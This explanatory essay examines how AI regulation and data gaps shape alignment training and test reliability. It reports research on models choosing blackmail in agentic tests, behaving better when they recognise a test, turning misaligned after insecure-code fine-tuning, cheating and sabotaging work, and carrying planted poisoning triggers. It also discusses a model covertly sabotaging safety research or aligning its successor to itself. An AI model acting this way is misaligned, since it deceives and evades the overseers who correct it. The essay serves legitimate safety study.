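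Someone also has to define neutrality before a developer can collect data for it. A developer can train a model to present both sides of the abortion debate, but someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides and which have a factual answer, and people disagree about that along political lines. A government that names one ideology as the problem has already made part of that decision. The order applies only to purchases, and agencies are entitled to choose their own tools. But a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers, and then the government's preferences would affect everyone who uses it.

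### Data limits and the image ban in the European Union

European law deals much more with what goes into a model. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks them to name the main public datasets and describe any licensed, user-supplied or synthetic data. For text from the web, most developers must list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content collected. The summary helps copyright holders and researchers find out where data came from, but developers don't have to include how many comparisons they used or who made them.

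Developers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows them to collect publicly accessible works for training unless the owner has opted out, and opt-outs for online material must be machine-readable. When a newspaper opts out, developers can't train on its archive without buying a licence. That archive may contain some of the best-edited writing available in a language with few speakers.

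Privacy law restricts feedback as well as pretraining text. The General Data Protection Regulation requires developers to have a legal basis for using personal data, and it gives special protection to information about health, religious beliefs and political opinions. Datasets that record how people differ over values often contain such information. For example, a developer who wants to know whether religious and secular raters prefer different condolence messages will usually need the raters' explicit consent to record their beliefs. Paid raters can consent when they sign up, but consent is much harder to get from millions of users whose conversations might reveal the same things.

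The EU has also begun to ban some outputs directly. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban on intimate imagery mainly targets sexual or nude images of real people made without their consent.

The same picture may be lawful if the person in it consented and prohibited if they didn't, so no collection of labelled pictures can teach an image model the difference. The practical solution is a broader rule, such as refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph or to produce sexual images of a named person. A developer can teach this rule with ordinary photographs and written requests, and can add a filter that checks finished images. The rule will also block some images of people who did consent,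 which seems reasonable given the protection it offers those who didn't.

Removing sexual images from the training data helps, but a model that has learned anatomy from medical or artistic images may still be able to combine it with a real person's face. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, so a developer can't lawfully collect examples to train a filter or freely generate them to test one. It has to rely on indirect methods, such as combining a filter for nudity with one that estimates age, or on organisations with legal permission to handle the material.

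### Which rules create scarcity

Restrictions on inputs, such as copyright opt-outs, consent requirements and China's 5 per cent rule, are the main cause of scarcity because they take away data that a developer would otherwise have. They do the most damage when the missing data is hard to replace, as with conversations between a chatbot and people in distress, whereas a developer can replace a lost web forum with other text fairly easily.

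Prescribing outputs requires more examples, but models and paid writers can produce them, and the 6,400 state-scripted articles suggest that the number can be small. Honest feedback on political questions, however, becomes scarce in China. The labels record what the authorities permit, so a developer can't learn from them what Chinese users would prefer to read about their own government.

Mandatory tests take time and money and may delay a release by months, but they also produce data. A company that writes 70,000 test questions can use many of them in later training, and China's standard suggests using the safety questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Training on the test questions makes a good score weaker evidence of how the model will answer other questions.

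### For and against prescribing values

Without such rules, a few companies would decide how models used by hundreds of millions of people should behave. A law is public, and in a democracy voters can change it. It can also protect people who never agreed to a company's terms, such as a woman whose colleague asks an image model to make a fake nude photo of her. Even China's rules seem to have had some benefits. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, researchers outside the country have found that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower chance of steering people towards self-harm.

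The free-expression case against the rules is strongest where the rules protect the state from criticism. A prohibition on harming the "national image" has no clear limit, and a developer who has to guess will block more than the law requires. Users may not notice, because a chatbot gives a single fluent answer with no sign of what it left out, while a search engine that removes a page can still return others. Waight and colleagues warn that this separates information from its source, "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text".

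The effects also cross borders. A person in Australia has the right to make a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, but several American models refused to write one. Gemini 3 Pro referred to criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, though officials in those countries did not have to ask Google for the refusals.

These objections are much weaker against a ban on sexual images of people who didn't consent, because the law protects an identifiable victim and the developer can follow it without hiding facts from the public. They apply fully to a rule that prevents a chatbot from telling people in China who Liu Xiaobo was. Better labelling can't fix that rule, because a developer who follows it perfectly will still mislead its users.

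## How gaps in the data affect reliability

A neural network computes an output from any input, so a model will act even in situations that no example covers. How well it behaves in them depends on what it happened to learn from the rest of its training. China's national standard lets a developer pass its own tests on a sample of 1,600 questions, but users will ask the model millions of questions that nobody wrote down beforehand, and some will connect it to email accounts, databases and other tools that it never used in training.

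### What fills the gap

The best-documented gap is in Claude 4's safety training data, which came almost entirely from chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed this gap for the model's blackmail results, though they also considered whether training on other skills had encouraged the behaviour. They thought the gap left Claude to fall back on patterns from its pretraining text. Safety data from chats had been enough while people mostly used models for chat, but not once they began to use them as agents.

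The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly good. Documents about well-behaved AI and better safety examples each reduced the misbehaviour without other changes to the training. Reinforcement learning also kept improving the models' behaviour, which would be surprising if it had caused the problem. But those reinforcement learning runs used only tasks about avoiding harm, so they provide little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills had contributed.

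Nearly all the safety examples showed a person making a request in a chat, which helps explain the fallback. "Don't harm people" and "don't harm people when someone asks you to in a chat" fit these examples equally well, so they could not determine which rule the model learned. A scenario in which an email agent has a goal, a secret and a deadline closely resembles the opening of a thriller, and the second rule doesn't cover it.

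If this account is right, making safe behaviour depend less on whether the input looks like a chat should help, even if the model learns no new behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested something close to this with reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the original tasks consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model, with a short system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) or none. The team left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and every conversation still included a person, so the new tasks looked very little like the blackmail test.

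Models trained on a mixture of plain and altered tasks improved faster on the honeypots, but it is unclear how much faster. The paper's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misalignment, while the detailed results describe the improvement as small but significant, and neither section gives a figure. The team also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the unused tools. Still, a program can add tool definitions to thousands of existing prompts with very little effort, which makes this one of the easiest ways for a developer to try to improve coverage.

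The same kind of gap can open again when training methods change. Developers are rapidly adding new kinds of reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that standard safety data may not carry over to these methods as well as it did before. A developer that changes its capability training therefore has to check its safety data again, even if the values it wants the model to have have not changed.

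### How training on one value changes the others

When the training data leaves out a value, the model's behavior on that value depends on the other values it was trained on, as well as on pretraining. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026. They trained four open-weight base models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, then tested each trained model on all 66 values they had taken from Anthropic's constitution.

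Every test scenario forces a choice between two values. The team generated 20 scenarios for each of 2,029 pairs of values and kept 11,188 after checking their quality. It measured how training changed a model's score for each value, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it is half of the possible increase, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5 because it is half of the possible decrease.

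Training moved models towards the chosen value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the model and the training method. It also had large effects on other values. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preference pairs, the average effect was 0.33 on the chosen value and, ignoring direction, 0.18 on other values. In that model's worst case, training on one value reduced adherence to another by 79 per cent.

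A developer would like to predict how training on one value will affect others. Liu and colleagues ranked pairs of values by similarity, using several measures, and checked how well each ranking correlated with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Comparing the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity when it followed each value and when it went against it, and gave 0.45. Squaring that figure suggests that they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. No similarity measure could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect privacy more than training on privacy affects honesty.

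People who write a specification mostly judge whether its principles fit together by reading them, but the figure of 0.05 suggests that reading is a poor guide to how the principles will interact in training. The study also found that when two models had the same kind of training, their patterns of side effects correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94, even across model families and sizes. A developer with twenty principles could instead train a small model on each one, measure the side effects, and use the results to plan the data for a larger model. The small and large models would need the same training method, because the correlation between fine-tuning on demonstrations and training on preference pairs was only 0.58 to 0.69. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds in the very largest models.

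Models may also be easier to push away from their values when those values fit together badly. The team trained a model on each of 64 combinations of six values, then inserted a reply that broke those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it. Models returned to their values more often when the six values were more alike in internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not reliably related to how often models returned to them.

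The study has important gaps of its own. It began with 211 statements from the constitution and dropped any that needed tools or a long conversation to test, which excludes the setting where Claude 4 failed. It also dropped statements about catastrophic harm, because models tended to refuse to write the bad examples that the method requires. One model labelled the training pairs, wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so its errors could have affected all three.

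### When almost everyone agrees

A reward model also fills gaps in the data by using the comparisons people made to infer the ones they didn't. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this inference becomes fragile when preferences are nearly unanimous.

Suppose that raters prefer response A to B with probability p, and B to C with probability q. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer A to C is

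P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq))

If p is 0.98 and q is 0.02, A and C both score 3.89 above B, so their scores are equal. The table shows the effect of changing p slightly while q stays at 0.02.

| A preferred to B | Choices of B in 1,000 comparisons with A | Predicted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | 40% |
| 98% | 20 | 50% |
| 99% | 10 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

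A near-unanimous vote shows clearly which response is better but very little about how much better it is. Suppose two responses each beat a third in 980 of 1,000 comparisons. The model would predict an even match between them, but changing ten labels in favour of one would turn that into a two-to-one preference. If each had won half its comparisons, the same change would move the prediction by only one percentage point. Near 0 and 1, a small change in probability means a large change in the gap between two scores. Going from 50 to 51 per cent widens the gap by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 per cent widens it by 0.70.

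Chance alone can cause errors of this size. If raters prefer A to B 98 per cent of the time and the developer collects 100 comparisons, there is a 40 per cent chance that B wins at most once. There is a 13 per cent chance that B never wins. In that case, no finite gap between the two scores fits the data best, because widening the gap always reduces the loss a little more. The reward model's final scores then depend on when training stops and on whatever else limits the scores, neither of which is related to values.

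Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether language models show the same sensitivity. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on datasets of invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied between datasets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. For some pairs of animals, fairly small changes in the data took the trained model from almost never preferring one animal to almost always preferring it. A second model, Zephyr, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the changes were more gradual. Not every jump came where the theory predicted, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the models' existing biases and to difficulties in training.

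They also found the problem in a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. The test prompt asked for help with hurting someone. The reward model gave a reply that questioned the user's motives a 99.9 per cent probability of being better than a harmful answer, and gave a slightly reworded version 98.2 per cent. Against a shorter harmful answer, the original reply got 95 per cent, but the reworded one got only 44 per cent. A policy trained on those scores would learn to favour a harmful answer over a good refusal. The researchers constructed this example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. But strong preferences are common in that reward model. It gave the rater's choice a probability of at least 99 per cent in 21 per cent of 8,552 pairs, compared with only 2 per cent for an older, smaller reward model.

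A developer would expect the most lopsided votes on safety principles. Nearly every rater will prefer refusing a dangerous request to fulfilling it, so the comparisons will show which response is better but not clearly by how much. The size of that gap matters when safety has to be weighed against another principle that also had near-unanimous support. The developer could compare the two principles directly, but would have to know which pairs will matter. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs, though each label costs more. A developer can also weaken the strongest preferences, as Anthropic did when it kept its feedback model's probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent, but the reward model then no longer represents how strongly people feel.

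### How little data can undo alignment

Training on a small amount of data can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should rule over people. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said the code was for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure in that version, so the first model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write it.

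OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore such a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported later that year that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary chat-based safety training made that model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent, the same gap as in Claude 4. Liu and colleagues review 2026 research in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and considerably less accurate. They also cite a study in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across a wide range of tests, so broad generalisation can help developers too.

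Data that someone plants on purpose can affect a model in even smaller amounts. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. A rule that 98 per cent of the data must be acceptable, as in China's standard, does not protect against this.

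The experiment only got models to produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and it didn't establish that the same number of documents could teach a large model something more dangerous. Detecting planted behaviour may be the harder part, since the behaviour Canale planted in his models mostly remained when the corrective examples lacked its trigger.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety even when the data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. Its rate of harmful answers rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. A follow-up study in 2024 offered an explanation. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a small shift in how the model begins its answers can remove much of the protection. The benefits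 of midtraining can fade too, as some did after midtraining on documents about Anthropic's constitution and about compassion for animals.

These findings suggest that damaging alignment takes far less data than building it, although repairing the damage can take as little data as causing it when developers know exactly what has gone wrong. Developers have to find every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Customers can also damage alignment unintentionally when they fine-tune a model, so developers can't rely on tests run before then, however good the results were.

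### What a clean test result can show

If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Highest failure rate still consistent with the test | Trials without a failure | Trials for each of 190 pairs of principles |
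|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 57,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 570,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 57 million |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a product that handles 10 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for the same bound from 300,000 to about 474,000. Having people check 300,000 answers at the Llama 2 price would cost $1.7 million. A model judge is far cheaper, but if it misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice as high. Even so, a large developer could afford this test for a single principle. The bigger difficulty is that tests of language models rarely satisfy the formula's assumptions.

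One assumption behind the bound is that the trials are independent. Developers often produce large test sets by asking a model to write many variations on a few situations. If 300,000 prompts are variations on 300 situations, and the model being tested tends to get every version of a situation right or every version wrong, the test contains closer to 300 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 100.

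The formula also assumes that the test has the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose a model always mishandles one kind of request, which makes up one in a million test prompts. The model has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 300,000 trials without a failure. If a new feature then makes that request a thousand times as common, the model will fail once in every 1,000 uses, which is 100 times the upper bound from the test. In general, if no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the bound rises to 3k/n. For a situation that was absent from the test, k has no limit. Claude 4's safety training had the same weakness, because tool use was almost absent from the training data and then became common in use.

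Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the runs may have differed in other ways. If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials provide evidence about real use, and the bound weakens to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Developers usually can't reliably tell how many tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

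Training on a test's failures also makes the test less useful, as happened with the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it hides the symptom and leaves much of the cause in place. They also say that Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail tests does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere, and that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which it would choose catastrophic action.

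### Fixing gaps as they appear

Some researchers think that imperfect tests are good enough, because developers can learn from the failures that get through. Garriga-Alonso argues this in the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. When a bridge falls, he argues, engineers build the next one better, and AI developers can do the same as long as no single failure is fatal. He expects no failure to be fatal, because new models require enormous amounts of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than the models before them. Each well-aligned model can therefore help monitor and align the next.

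Some evidence so far supports this view. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in a test and greatly reduced it in later models, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Researchers also build misaligned models to practise detecting and correcting failures that have not yet happened in real use.

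Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned and that the present level of effort is working, but he worries about failures that would not appear in the data. A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could align it to itself instead of to the developer, without doing anything that looks like an attack. A model might also sabotage safety research just by reversing the sign of a few experimental results, and it might not need to mention this in its written reasoning. Garriga-Alonso replies that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the previous one, and he expects sabotage to leave signs in its reasoning or internal activity. But when Hubinger pointed out that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems, Garriga-Alonso accepted that this should lower confidence in his view.

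They also disagree about how far each model will be ahead of the one supervising it. Hubinger expects the gap to grow because he thinks capabilities are increasing exponentially, citing the length of tasks that models can complete and the revenue they earn. Another commenter, who worked on an index combining many benchmark scores, says progress on it looks linear, which would keep the gap constant. None of these figures measures how well one model can supervise another, so they don't settle the question. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

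The disagreement is about whether a serious failure will leave evidence that people can recognise before it does lasting harm. Flattery and needless refusals clearly do, so for failures like these, fixing gaps as they appear is sensible and often the only affordable policy. But if a model's sabotage goes unnoticed, raters and judges will label its work as good, and the developer will train the next model on those labels. More such data would make the problem worse. The optimists' argument therefore depends on methods for detecting hidden failures, such as examining a model's internal activity, and those methods need testing on models that are actually trying to avoid detection.

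Suppose a developer's internal tests find that a new model sometimes exceeds its permissions, and the developer cancels the release. The tests would have worked as the optimists hope, by finding a serious failure before the public had access to the model.

But the result would not show that missing data was the cause. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing tasks could teach it to ignore limits even if its training data contained many examples of respecting them. The result also would not show how many failures the tests had missed, in this model or in earlier ones. If the developer then trained the model on the failures it had found, passing the same tests would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed. The developer would need new tests that were not used in the training.
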